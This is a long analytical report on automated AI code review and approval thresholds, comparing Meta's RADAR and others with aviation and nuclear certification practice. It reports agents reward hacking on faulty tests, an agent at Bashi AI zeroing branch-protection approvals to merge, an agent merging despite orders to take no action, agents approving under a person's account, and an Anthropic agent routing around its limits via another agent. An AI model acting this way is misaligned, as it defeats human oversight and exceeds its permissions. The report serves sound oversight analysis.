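| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
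| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude got ten programs wrong. When it reviewed its own work, it fixed three of them and broke three that had been right. Codex, which comes from another company, also fixed three of the ten but broke 13 that had been right. Codex got 33 programs wrong and fixed 21 of them itself, while Claude fixed 26. Either model could fix many of Codex's mistakes on review, but those left by Claude, the stronger author, were mostly hard ones. If that pattern holds, self-review will catch a smaller share of mistakes as coding agents improve.

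*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports better results from mixing models. Claude wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and scripts, then planted 150 errors in them. Two Claude reviews found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't clearly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so some of the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. On code alone, a single Claude review scored slightly higher than a single GPT-5.4 review. The study also had only one author and used a small set of planted errors, which a model may find easier to spot than mistakes it makes unintentionally.

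A model can find some of its own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 pieces of AI-written code with proven security flaws and asked the model that wrote each one to look for vulnerabilities. The models recognised 70 of the 89. They could detect these flaws but had still written them, so a separate review with a clear purpose was worthwhile.

A mistake that comes from not knowing a rule is much harder for a reviewer to catch. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted errors that broke specialised conventions, then asked four AI reviewers to find them. One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude said the swapped figures were correct in all five attempts, while Google's Gemini caught the swap every time. All four reviewers missed an error in the rules for coding medical diagnoses. Tests written from the rules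 caught every error, though Zietsman wrote the tests knowing where the errors were.

These experiments were tiny, but they suggest that new evidence is a better source of independence than another model. Someone can give the reviewer the airline's fuel rules, or a test based on them, which the author may not have had. Running the program can also reveal a fault that both models would miss when reading it.

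Public records can't show how often AI authors and reviewers miss the same faults in ordinary work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out that these records rarely identify the model behind a tool or list the faults that everyone missed. It proposes planting known faults in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model or an unrelated one.

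### Anthropic's narrow reviewers

Clinton's answer is more confident than this evidence supports. One reason Clinton gives for assigning each of Anthropic's review agents a narrow task is that "they do not share biases and blindspots". Narrow tasks do help. An agent that looks only for login faults is less likely to run out of attention before it reaches them, and if it malfunctions, another agent may catch the mistake.

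But giving a model a narrow task directs its attention without changing what it knows. If Anthropic's agents all run on Claude, and Claude misunderstands how some encryption library works, each agent may make the same mistake. Separate sessions don't obviously help either. Song found that when Claude's review was moved to a new session, without the original request, its findings matched the same-session findings about as closely as two ordinary repeats match each other.

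Using many agents can also give a false sense of security. If ten agents review a change but only one looks for login faults, the change has been reviewed for login faults only once.

Anthropic could use the malicious changes it already plants to measure how often its review agents miss the same faults. Suppose two agents that look for the same kind of fault each miss 20 out of 100. If they miss independently, about four faults should get past both. If 15 do, the second agent adds very little. Clinton publishes no such count, so the claim that the agents don't share blind spots is best read as a design goal.

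### Cheating that spreads between agents

The arithmetic so far treats each change as a separate event, but agents read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass. The honest response was to fail the test or report that it was wrong. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, a form of reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a passing score).

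Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Vaid also added an AI reviewer that ran on the same model as the agents writing the code. It approved only one of 172 cheats, so agents that share a model don't always share a blind spot. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, cheated anyway. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test.

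Coding agents at a software company may read old pull requests, including rejected ones, so a bad shortcut may serve as an example for the next agent even after a reviewer rejects it. Bad changes could then arrive in clusters instead of at the steady rate that Dodge's sampling plan assumes. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests that researchers try removing rejected cheats from the shared record. After three rounds, 12% of agents in the networks were cheating when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% without warnings.

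Agents also cheated more when told the approval rule. Vaid told 68 agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and 30 of them cheated, compared with four of the 68 agents that saw an empty team record and no such statement. Claude Ship keeps its approval policy in the customer's repository, where a coding agent may be able to read it, so customers should test whether their agents start writing code to suit the policy.

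The danger depends heavily on the model and the problem. Nearly all of these results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

### When an agent approves under a person's name

A company can also lose its independent human check without noticing. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this happening at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. Manji, the company's technical lead, was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company protects its customers' data.

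From 3 to 16 October 2026, people and agents at Bashi merged 263 changes into the main branch. Each had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's, as the company's rule required. But for 71 of them (27%), an AI agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji. Of the 71 changes, 57 also showed signs that an agent had helped write them.

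This doesn't prove that no human decided. Manji had sometimes made the decision and let an agent pass it on, and had sometimes left the decision to the agent. Neither Manji nor GitHub recorded who had made each decision. Without that record, a company can't compare human-approved changes with AI-approved ones.

The other approvals weren't purely human either. One of Bashi's two engineers described letting agents read each change, run the tests and draft the review, then checking their findings before approving. That engineer can catch the agents' false alarms, but may never look at code the agents didn't mention.

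Bashi's agents could also turn off the rule. On 29 September, before the company enforced it consistently, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change, and restored the rule ten seconds later. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from people, and letting only people change the protection settings.

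The Anthropic agent that asked another Claude instance to push its fix shows why restricting one account may not be enough. The first agent needed only permission to post in company channels, because the other agent could write code. An agent's limits must therefore account for which other agents it can reach.

Anthropic had separated the agents so they would check each other, but the second agent also gave the first a way around its limits. If Anthropic had automated approval for that kind of change, the next check might have been another copy of Claude instead of the human reviewer who stopped the fix.

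## What does outside certification add to a company's own approval?

Aviation regulators reserve independent checks mainly for software that could do the most harm, rather than requiring a second person to read every line of an aircraft's code. They also want proof that any tool replacing a required check works. Both rules come from DO-178C, an aircraft software standard completed in 2011 by a joint committee of RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European aviation standards bodies.

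The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way to meet the regulations. A manufacturer can propose another method, but if it chooses DO-178C, it must follow all the parts that apply.

### Levels set by the worst that could happen

DO-178C assigns software to a level based on how badly its failure could affect an aircraft. Each level has a list of objectives, and someone independent must check some of them.

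| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some people on board | 69 | 18 |
| C | major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | minor: a slightly smaller safety margin or a slightly heavier workload | 26 | 2 |

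Software that can't affect safety is Level E and has no objectives. The number of objectives that need independence is three higher at every level in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. The lower figures fit better with a NASA study for the FAA. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) lists 13 verification objectives that need independence at Level B, which leaves five for quality assurance.

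One objective is to show that the source code does what its detailed requirements specify. This check isn't required at Level D. It is required at Level C, where the programmer who wrote the code may do it, and from Level B upward, where someone else must. An airliner can therefore carry code that only its author has read, as long as a failure would be no worse than major. By that standard, a website can reasonably let some low-stakes changes merge without a second reader.

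A small edit to Level A software must still meet the Level A objectives, even if a model rates the edit unlikely to fail. Level C code also requires much more evidence than most web programmers produce, including tests that run every statement in the program.

*Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from the testing-tool vendor LDRA, summarises the official guidance on independence. The checker must be a different person from the author, but can have the same employer and boss. A tool can replace the person if its check is equivalent. The purpose is to stop one misunderstanding from affecting both the code and its check. Where independence is required, the person who wrote the code therefore can't also write the tests based on its detailed requirements. An AI agent that wrote both would break this rule. Using a second copy of the same model might satisfy the wording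 but defeat the purpose, because models often share mistakes.

DO-178C also depends on a safety assessment and requirements that are produced elsewhere. Holloway and Graydon warn that serious errors are more likely to get through if the safety assessment wrongly puts dangerous software at Level D. If the requirements are wrong, engineers may follow the standard perfectly and still build the wrong thing. Holloway and Graydon conclude that DO-178C alone would serve programmers badly if they normally write their own requirements, as many at software companies do.

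### When a tool replaces a check

If a tool takes over a check, its user may have to show that the tool is fit for the job. Aviation engineers call this tool qualification, and a companion standard, DO-330, covers it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two standards bodies, explains in *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) that a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. A compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, usually doesn't need qualification, because engineers test the finished program.

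An AI reviewer wouldn't need qualification in shadow mode, where a person still judges every change. It would need qualification once its approval replaced the person's, even if the company had built it in-house.

DO-178C uses three criteria to decide how much evidence a tool needs. Level 1 is the strictest of the five qualification levels. The last column applies the criteria to code approval.

| Criterion | What the tool can do | Qualification level | Equivalent in code approval |
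| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | insert an error, because its output becomes part of the software | 1 for Level A software, 2 for B, 3 for C, 4 for D | a coding agent whose changes nobody verifies |
| 2 | miss an error, when the company also uses its result to drop or reduce other checks or development steps | 4 for Levels A and B, 5 for C and D | a reviewer whose approval also cancels a separate security review |
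| 3 | miss an error, with no effect on other checks | 5 | a reviewer that replaces only a person's reading of the code |

RADAR's automated reviewer meets at least the third criterion. It would meet the second if Meta also used its approvals to justify other reductions, such as a shorter trial release. Meta's risk score is harder to classify because it predicts problems without checking whether the code is correct. The second criterion seems closest, since Meta uses the score to justify skipping a check that someone else would have made. Claude Ship's repair agents would meet the first criterion if nobody verified their repairs, because those repairs become part of the product.

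A company that approves its own tool has a reason to choose the most lenient reading of the rules. In aviation, an FAA engineer must confirm that the developer has given a tool the right qualification level, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). Nobody outside Meta does a similar check for RADAR.

### The evidence a reviewer would owe

Most aviation tools are at level 5, which has 14 objectives compared with 76 at level 1. Holloway and Graydon set out what those 14 are meant to establish. A company qualifying an AI reviewer at this level would owe roughly the following:

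- a description of the human check it replaces and the code it will work on
- a detailed list of the faults it must catch and the changes it must send to a person
- test results showing that the installed version, with the company's own instructions and settings, does this
- reasons to believe that doing this is enough to replace the human check
- records that identify the exact version tested
- a review by someone independent of whether the company followed its plan
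- known problems and their effects
- agreement with the certification authority on what counts as sufficient evidence

Vercel, for example, would have to list the 8% of security changes that its model fails to label high-risk, and explain why its other safeguards make those misses acceptable. Meta would have to test whether its reviewer's confidence score of 8 out of 10 reflects how often the reviewer is right.

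At level 5, the applicant doesn't need to show how the tool was developed. A company could therefore try to qualify a reviewer built on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI without knowing how the model was trained. At level 4, the applicant must also provide detailed requirements for the tool and evidence that its program meets them. It's hard to see what that evidence would be for a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. A company that used an AI reviewer to justify dropping other checks on its most critical code would face this problem.

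Even the level 5 tests would be difficult. A conventional checking tool normally gives the same answer each time it reads the same code, but a language model may catch a fault on one run and miss it on the next, so the company would have to specify a catch rate for each kind of fault. By the rule of three, the model would have to catch about 300 planted faults of one kind without a miss before the company could show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100.

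When a qualified tool or its environment changes, the FAA expects the developer to analyse the effects and may require them to verify or qualify the tool again. A model upgrade or a reworded prompt would count as a change. Qualification also applies only to a tool's use on a specific aircraft system, so evidence from RADAR wouldn't by itself qualify PyTorch's GreenLight, even though GreenLight copies RADAR's design.

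However, a company could save a lot of work by qualifying one automated reviewer instead of every coding agent whose code that reviewer checks. The Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that a tool that writes code needs no qualification if its output is verified independently, and DO-330 discusses using a qualified tool for that verification.

### Aviation's unfinished rules for machine learning

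These standards depend on engineers being able to trace each piece of code to a requirement. That doesn't work for a system that learned its behaviour from examples, so aviation regulators are writing separate rules for machine learning.

EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA allowed three months for comments and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal leaves generative AI, which most AI code reviewers use, for a later extension. EASA has also published a draft concept paper on more advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

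The industry is preparing its own standard, ED-324, through a joint committee created in 2019. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The target publication date was June 2026, about seven years after the committee began (SAE International and EUROCAE, slides, 2025).

In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA asks for evidence that an AI system works safely within declared limits, including tests of its robustness and continued monitoring of its performance. It also asks for controls on how the developer collected, selected and labelled the training data. A company that rents its AI reviewer from a developer could monitor performance itself, but it would need the developer's help to meet the data requirements.

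The proposals mainly concern AI used in aviation itself. A code reviewer is a development tool, so the tool qualification rules are still the better guide. But aviation has no finished rule for language models that software companies could borrow, and waiting for one would have taken years. Bailey reports that EASA wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", which fairly describes the early stages of RADAR.

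### What the regulator adds

A company could adopt much of this voluntarily. It could define levels, write a qualification plan and have an independent person check the results. Outside certification would add several things that the company can't easily provide for itself.

Outside certification first holds the company to an external standard. Manufacturers help to draft aviation standards, including DO-178C, but no manufacturer can rewrite one when its project is late. However, Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C rarely explains why its objectives are sufficient. The experts who wrote it agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but often disagreed about why.

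The regulator can also see the evidence. A manufacturer using DO-178C must give the FAA any supporting records it requests, so the manufacturer has to produce them even if the FAA never looks. Engineers who know that a sceptical outsider may read their reasoning have a motive to make sure it is sound.

If the evidence is poor, the regulator can refuse approval or reverse a delegate's decision. Anyone with the authority to stop RADAR gets it from Meta, which also wants faster merging.

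Certification also spreads information about failures beyond the company where they happened. US manufacturers must report certain dangerous failures to the FAA, usually within 24 hours of identifying them. A developer who wants to reuse old aircraft software must look for safety problems in its earlier installations and plan how to resolve them. Software companies sometimes publish accounts of their outages, but Vercel has no right to see which changes Meta's reviewer wrongly approved.

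Finally, misleading an outside certifier such as the FAA can be a crime. US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy over what it told the agency about the 737 MAX. An engineer who exaggerates the accuracy of an internal AI reviewer is more likely to have to answer to a manager than to a prosecutor.

### Paper safety

Outside approval can also create false confidence. A Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had been judged safe in a recent safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

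Haddon-Cave, a judge who had led the official inquiry, describes how this happened in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The Ministry of Defence had paid the aircraft's manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds to write the safety case. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. The manufacturers had left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

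Haddon-Cave's inquiry report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), calls this "paper safety". Independent review doesn't help if the reviewer fails to read the evidence critically. The Ministry had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but the report criticised it for failing to check that the manufacturers had assessed all the hazards and dealt with all the risks.

Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry that auditors of British safety cases tended to check paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor of code approval could make the same mistake by confirming that every unreviewed change scored below the 50th percentile without asking why the company chose that threshold.

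Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable". He recommended keeping them, but making them short and easy to understand and giving front-line staff a major role in writing them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that nobody starts by assuming the system is safe. ONR's guidance for British nuclear inspectors now includes an appendix on the Nimrod failings. In the same guidance, ONR tells inspectors to check that an operator can trace the limits in its safety case to the plant itself. For code, an inspector would compare the documented threshold with the live settings, which would quickly resolve the conflicting descriptions of Meta's OrgA.

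In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 programs, raises the more basic objection that people asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Leveson wants them to look for ways the system could cause harm, and notes that there has been little careful research on whether safety cases work.

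This objection applies strongly to a team with thousands of changes in its queue, because the team already wants to loosen automated approval. A language model makes the problem worse, since it can produce a long, orderly argument for almost any threshold in minutes. A company could reduce the bias by paying someone to argue against each proposed loosening and giving that person full access to the incident records.

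### Can live data replace the documents?

For common, visible faults, a software engineer could rightly object that paperwork is a poor substitute for watching the software run. Meta can see today which of yesterday's changes failed, whereas the Nimrod safety case went unused. An inspector would learn more about broken pages from a month of live RADAR data than from any written argument.

But the Nimrod fleet also had decades of operating data. Crews and engineers saw fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and Haddon-Cave found that people came to accept them as normal instead of acting on the warning. A software company can get used to small outages in the same way, particularly if engineers fix them quickly.

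Aviation lets companies use data as well as documents. The contents list in the FAA's guide to DO-178C includes a product's service history among the alternative methods. An applicant has to address whether the history is relevant, whether there is enough of it, and how problems were collected and analysed. Meta's incident record might be large enough, but an outside examiner would have more questions about its relevance to the newly admitted band and about who decided what counted as an incident.

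### Audits of security and accounts

Software companies face some outside scrutiny, though it mostly concerns other risks. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm checks a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of CPAs. The criteria require the company to test and approve changes, but let it choose how.

SOC 2 audits do some good. Manji discovered the agent-submitted approvals at Bashi AI while preparing for one. But a SOC 2 auditor normally checks whether staff followed the company's policy. If that policy allowed software to approve changes below the 50th percentile, the auditor might ask how the company had assessed the risks, but wouldn't normally judge whether the 50th percentile was safe.

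Financial audits have more force. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires larger companies listed in the United States to have an outside auditor report on their controls over financial reporting, which can include controls on changes to accounting software. Executives who knowingly certify false reports can go to prison. Meta keeps code covered by this law out of RADAR's automatic approvals, which suggests that a strict outside audit can affect what a company automates. But the audit doesn't cover the threshold for automatically approving the rest of Meta's code.

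### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to product certification. It sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU, and most of its obligations apply from 11 December 2027. The amount of outside assessment required depends on the type of product.

| Kind of product | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- |
| Most products, such as photo-editing programs | the manufacturer |
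| Important products in class I, such as web browsers and password managers | the manufacturer, if it fully follows recognised standards; otherwise an outside body |
| Important products in class II, such as firewalls | an outside body |
| Critical products, such as smartcards | an outside body, with a European security certificate if the Commission requires one |

The European Commission has estimated that about 90% of products are in the first row. An ordinary website generally isn't covered, although an app and the remote services it depends on can be.

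Under the Act, a change that affects a product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose counts as a substantial modification, and the product needs a new assessment. Like a nuclear operator under 50.59, the manufacturer makes the first judgement using a test that someone else wrote. Authorities can later demand its documents and order it to fix or withdraw the product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

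Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. They don't have to report an outage caused by an ordinary bug.

For most products, nobody outside the company will examine the code approval threshold. The most likely exception is a manufacturer that asks an outside body to approve its whole quality system instead of an individual product. That body would examine how the manufacturer controls design and production, so it could reasonably ask which code changes are merged without a person reading them. But the Act doesn't set a limit on such changes for the body to enforce.

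### Assessors inside the AI companies

AI developers have recently begun to let outsiders work inside their offices. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

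Access to private evidence can change an assessor's conclusions. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, and tentatively agreed. But examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies can still redact important evidence. In November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster.

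Unlike bank examiners, these assessors have no legal power and can't stop a release. Their published work has mainly been about the models' behaviour and the pace of research. It could touch on code review, because to sabotage a company's software, a model would have to get its changes approved. But neither company has announced that an assessor will examine its code approval threshold.

On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary. The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors must check.

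Meta's inclusion on the list matters most here because Meta published a numerical threshold and then raised it. If the January standards cover the approval of AI-written code, Meta's auditor could become the first outsider required to ask why half of all changes may qualify for automated approval. If the standards cover only the dangers of the AI models themselves, Meta could pass the audit without anyone asking about RADAR.

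## Would Meta's relaxation have passed these rules?

On the published evidence, Meta's relaxation would not have passed. A nuclear operator that asks to loosen a limit must estimate how much risk the change adds, and Adams and colleagues give no such estimate for Meta's move from the 25th to the 50th percentile. Meta may have the figures, and they may be reassuring, but the published results would look the same whether the looser threshold was harmless or caused ten times as many incidents.

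### What the averages hide

Adams and colleagues use the same two figures, a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of their incident rate, as evidence for both RADAR as a whole and the looser threshold. They don't give separate rates for before and after the relaxation, or any rate for the changes it newly admitted. They also don't give exact dates, for confidentiality reasons.

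The invented rates below, in incidents per 100,000 changes, show why this matters. The two bands contain equal numbers of changes.

| Case | Old band | Newly admitted band | Both bands together | All other changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New band is equally safe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 250 |
| New band is riskier | 1 | 9 | 5 | 250 |

In both cases, RADAR's incident rate is a fiftieth of the rate elsewhere. But in the second case, the relaxation raised RADAR's rate from 1 to 5 while doubling the number of changes, so automatically approved code caused ten times as many incidents.

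The average could hide an even higher incident rate in the new band if Meta relaxed the threshold late in the study. If that band supplied only a tenth of the changes, it could have 41 incidents per 100,000 and the overall rate would still be 5.

A ratio also depends on the rate in the comparison group. If more AI-written code doubled the incident rate outside RADAR, the rate inside could double too, and Adams and colleagues would still report one-fiftieth. They also divide incidents by all the changes RADAR reviewed, although it merged only 62% of them. If the merged changes caused all the incidents, their rate was about one thirty-first of the rate elsewhere, which is higher than one-fiftieth but still very low.

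Meta could settle much of this by sorting RADAR's incidents by risk score and dividing by the number of merged changes in each band.

### The selection effect

Meta picks changes for automatic approval because it expects them to be safe. They should therefore cause fewer incidents than other changes even if the automated reviewer contributes nothing.

Meta's older data give a rough idea of how large this selection effect is. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* tested the risk score on 181,052 changes from 2023, which caused 305 serious failures. The riskier half of the changes caused 5.5 times as many failures as the safer half when ranked by the model Meta was using at the time, and 7.7 times as many when ranked by the best model tested. Automated approval probably didn't contribute to that gap, since Meta (2022) had told its engineers that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception".

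If RADAR's changes all came from the safer half and all other changes came from the riskier half, the score alone would explain a factor of 5.5 to 7.7 of the fiftyfold difference. RADAR's other filters probably explain much of the remainder, because they favour safe work such as deleting dead code and adding tests. A low incident rate among changes selected this way is therefore weak evidence of how well RADAR replaces a human reviewer.

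The same problem appears in reverse in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025), which reports that changes at Meta with more reviewers were more likely to cause outages. Engineers ask more people to review the changes that worry them, and some of those changes fail anyway, so the extra reviewers presumably don't cause the outages. It would be just as wrong to conclude from RADAR's figures that removing reviewers makes code safer.

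The right comparison is between similar changes with and without human review. Suppose Meta takes 200,000 low-risk changes and has people review half of them. The reviewed half causes two incidents and the unreviewed half causes five, while other changes cause 250 per 100,000. The unreviewed changes have one-fiftieth the incident rate of those other changes, but dropping human review has still more than doubled the number of incidents they cause.

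Vercel came closer to this comparison. It had no reverts among 671 unreviewed low-risk pull requests and two among 513 reviewed ones. But if review made no difference, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. The result is therefore very weak evidence about whether review helped, and it is weaker still because engineers chose which pull requests to have reviewed.

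Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and the kinds of change that qualified may have shifted during the study. Meta may also have admitted new sources, altered the model or revised the validation rules around the time it relaxed the threshold. They say their result "is not a causal estimate" and leave the question of how often defects escape RADAR to future work.

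Incident rates also change for reasons unrelated to the approval threshold. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, the share of changes causing serious failures was 0.23% in the data up to May 2023 and 0.17% from July to October. A company that had raised its threshold that June might have concluded that loosening approval had cut the rate of serious failures by about a quarter.

Despite these caveats, Adams and colleagues conclude that the relaxation increased automatic approvals "without degrading safety". Their evidence supports the weaker claim that RADAR's overall incident rate remained low after the relaxation.

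### What the experts found

The best evidence in Meta's favour may be a footnote stating that domain experts examined every incident and that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". If this means that a human reviewer would have missed them all, it makes the right comparison, between what happened and what human review would have achieved for the same changes. But it could also mean that no human reviewer detected them, which would be unsurprising for changes that no human had reviewed.

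On a favourable reading, the finding is quite striking because hindsight should have pushed the experts towards the opposite conclusion. People who know about a fault usually find it easy to believe that someone should have spotted it. However, the experts were judging a system their employer wanted to expand, and Adams and colleagues don't say how many incidents the experts examined or how they reached their judgements.

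There may have been few incidents. If changes outside RADAR still fail at the 2023 rate of 0.17%, a fiftieth of that rate implies about 18 incidents among all the changes RADAR reviewed. Even if the experts were right about all 18, human reviewers might still catch as many as 15% of such incidents in the long run.

A blind test would be more convincing. Meta could mix the changes that caused incidents with harmless ones of the same kind, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and ask engineers which they would approve. This would show how many of the harmful changes reviewers catch, but not whether authors become less careful when they expect no human reviewer.

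### Seven borrowed tests

The first five tests below adapt the principles in the NRC's guide to risk-informed changes and treat the cumulative total as a separate test. The other two come from the rules for switching between levels of inspection and from outside certification. "Not reported" means Adams and colleagues don't give the information, so Meta might pass that test if it published more.

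| Test | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusions: do some changes need a human however low they score? | met | RADAR sends code covered by financial law, open-source code and changes needing extra reviews to people |
| Remaining layers of defence: are there other safeguards that don't share a weakness? | partly met | the AI reviewer, automatic checks and staged release remain, but there is no test of whether they fail together |
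| Size of added risk: is it small? | not reported | there is no incident rate for the newly admitted band |
| Cumulative total: does it stay within a limit? | not reported | daily caps apply to individual runbooks, and there is no limit on total expected incidents |
| Monitoring: does the company check the effects? | partly met | Meta tracks incidents and reverts but describes no sampling audit of approved changes |
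| Preset triggers: did Meta decide in advance what would tighten the limit? | partly met | an incident disqualifies a runbook, but no stated result lowers the threshold |
| Outside judgement: has an independent body assessed the evidence? | not reported | the only assessors described work for Meta |

Even the exclusions need a closer look, because the published list doesn't specifically mention, for example, changes that delete stored data. Another of Meta's rules may send those changes for extra review.

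The remaining safeguards also depend partly on the same risk score. Meta uses it in about 20 features, including ones that decide which changes may merge during a code freeze and which need a specially chosen reviewer. If the score is badly wrong about a change, that change could lose several protections at once.

Meta has also been adding safeguards. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the large-scale use of tests generated by a language model to catch bugs before a change merges. These tests run the code instead of just reading it, so they are a better extra layer than another AI reviewer. But the paper was published in October, months after Adams and colleagues published theirs, so it doesn't show how well the tests protected the newly admitted band when Meta relaxed the threshold.

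The total number of incidents matters as well as the rate per change. According to TechSpot, internal Meta posts reported that code changes to the company's platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year and that major technical and security incidents rose 40%. If both figures cover the same code and period, incidents per change fell by more than half even though the number of incidents grew. The incident figure isn't specific to RADAR, so it doesn't show that the relaxation did harm.

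Meta could reasonably reply that it has used the same score to loosen a limit successfully before. Mockus and colleagues report that when Meta replaced a stricter winter code freeze with one that held back only risky changes, 42% more changes merged than in the previous winter, and outages fell by 52%. This is good evidence that the score can be used to separate risky changes from safe ones, but weaker evidence about automatic approval, because Meta used the score to decide when changes could merge, and people still reviewed them.

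The NRC would probably ask Meta to resubmit its request with an incident rate for the new band, a limit on the total and a trigger for lowering the threshold. It might then approve the same change.

### What older practice predicts

Aviation and nuclear practice suggest four predictions about Meta's looser threshold, all of which could turn out to be wrong.

**Risk will concentrate in the newly admitted band.** In Meta's older data, the changes that the best model in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* ranked as the riskiest tenth failed 3.7 times as often as the next 40%, which failed about five times as often as the safer half. Risk probably keeps falling below the 50th percentile. The prediction fails if, in a sample large enough to reveal a difference, automatically approved changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles cause no more incidents per change than those below the 25th. That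 could happen if the automated reviewer rejects the riskier changes in the new band, which would be a success for RADAR.

**Audits will shrink after a quiet period.** The NRC inspected the Davis-Besse nuclear plant less and asked fewer questions about its condition because it thought well of the owner, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors. Inspectors knew of signs of leakage and corrosion but didn't recognise their importance. A software company will also be tempted to cut audits after a clean year, since cutting auditors who find nothing looks like an easy way to save money. The prediction is wrong if Meta spends as much time checking each thousand approved changes after a quiet year as it did before. Readers can test this only if Meta publishes how much checking it does.

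**Authors will shape changes to fit under the threshold.** Meta has evidence that authors respond to its risk score. In a randomised trial on more than 15,000 high-risk changes, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*) assigned an extra reviewer to some of the changes and warned authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk. This increased by 9.56% the share of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold.

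That may be good, since authors may have made their code safer. But they could also lower a score by splitting a large change into several small ones, without lowering the total risk. AI agents could do this on a much larger scale, especially if engineers favor runbooks that get changes approved.

Percentiles could hide such behaviour, because if Meta keeps re-ranking changes, half of them will always fall below the 50th percentile. Mockus and colleagues describe a better method for code freezes, in which Meta calculated a fixed cutoff from three to six months of past scores. With a fixed cutoff, the share of changes below it can rise above half, and raw scores can bunch just beneath it. The prediction is wrong if scores don't bunch this way after the relaxation, or if the bunched changes are as safe as earlier changes with the same scores.

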